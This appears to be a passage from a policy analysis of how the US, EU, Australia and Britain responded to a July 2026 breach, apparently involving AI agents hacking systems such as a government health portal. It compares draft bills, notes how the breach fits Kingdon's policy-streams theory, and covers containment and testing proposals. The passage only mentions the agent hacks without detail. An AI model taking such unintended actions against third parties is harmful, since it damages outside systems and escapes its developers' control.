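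The bills then moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill as early as mid-September. In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* counted three serious proposals, none of them a bipartisan Senate bill.

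| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the labs | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | Yes | No | No |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |

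All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the June draft had put that first. Transformer calls this a remarkable shift. The breach may have contributed by making it harder to argue that states should stand aside while Congress trusted the companies. But state officials and campaign groups had their own reasons to resist an override, and kept up the pressure. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding federal standards that left states free to go further.

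The SAFE AI Act would deal most directly with what went wrong in July. Evaluators would test models before a lab used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions against third parties. These measures are close to what Klonick recommended, so such remedies are still being debated despite her fear that alarm about powerful AI would displace them. The bill would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, which goes well beyond her diagnosis. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

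### Australia, Europe and Britain

Australia complained that OpenAI had taken a month to tell it about the breach of a government health portal. The complaint exposed a gap in the rules but has not yet led to a new reporting law.

The European Commission had more power to act, because its authority to fine AI providers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says the EU asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests beyond the law's reach, which would leave Europe's law with the same gap that Wallich described.

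British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of incidents. Burnham mainly warned about AI that improves itself, so the link with the breach is loose. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham wants international principles to come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

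### What held governments back

**Rivalry with China** made even supporters of regulation careful. *AI #179 Part 2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Senator Mark Warner, who wanted guardrails but also said that "America does need to win the AI race". The breach, which some took as a reason for restraint, also gave others a reason to build faster. Because Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for help, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Fortune that American policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Within a week of the disclosure, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations formed an alliance to promote open tools for defence.

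**President Trump's opposition to slowing down** limited what federal agencies would do. His administration took office intending to remove AI rules. It became more interventionist after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, but the accord still calls for companies to control their models better, not to build them more slowly. Trump, who wants faster development, can also veto a law that limits it.

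**Distrust of the companies** could either weaken or strengthen the case for regulation. Before the breach, Trump's adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of using "fearmongering" to shape regulation, and Stratechery's *Hugging Face* page dismisses Dario Amodei's plan to pace AI development as mostly "geared to political control of AI". Anthropic then gave its critics more material with a draft bill it had been showing to lawmakers, which leaked. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. But people who distrust the labs can just as easily conclude that promises are not enough, as the attorneys general and campaign groups argued.

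Legislatures are slow even when their members agree, and the timing of the breach added to the delay. It came shortly before the summer recess and the November elections. Any bill the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January, so the sponsors of the December bills will have to reintroduce them.

### The result against Kingdon's theory

The breach supplied the problem, one of Kingdon's three streams alongside policy and politics. Proposals were already waiting, including the June draft in Congress and the idea of an industry standards body. The politics were unfavourable, since the president wanted to press ahead and few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. Kingdon's theory would predict plenty of activity but no major law, and that is what happened. Officials mostly took steps that needed no legislative vote, such as sending subpoenas, filing a lawsuit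 and negotiating a voluntary accord.

The problem may also have taken longer to reach the public than the theory suggests. Interconnects argues that a widely shared resignation announcement in September drew mass attention to AI risk, and that the breach and the Navier–Stokes result had made the public more receptive to it. Years of earlier warnings had mostly stayed within the field. If that is right, the July breach mattered partly because it made a later, less dramatic event more persuasive.

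Four and a half months is a short time to judge by. Congress passed the 1962 drug law within three months of the main thalidomide story, but it took more than a year to respond to the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Kingdon's theory is also easy to fit to events afterwards, because someone can always name a missing stream. The next Congress will be a better test. Democrats will control it from January 2027 and several bills will be ready, so the politics will be more favourable than in July, though Trump could still veto a bill. If Congress passes a binding law without another serious incident, the change in politics will have mattered more than a new shock. If it acts only after another breach, the case for part (d) will be stronger.
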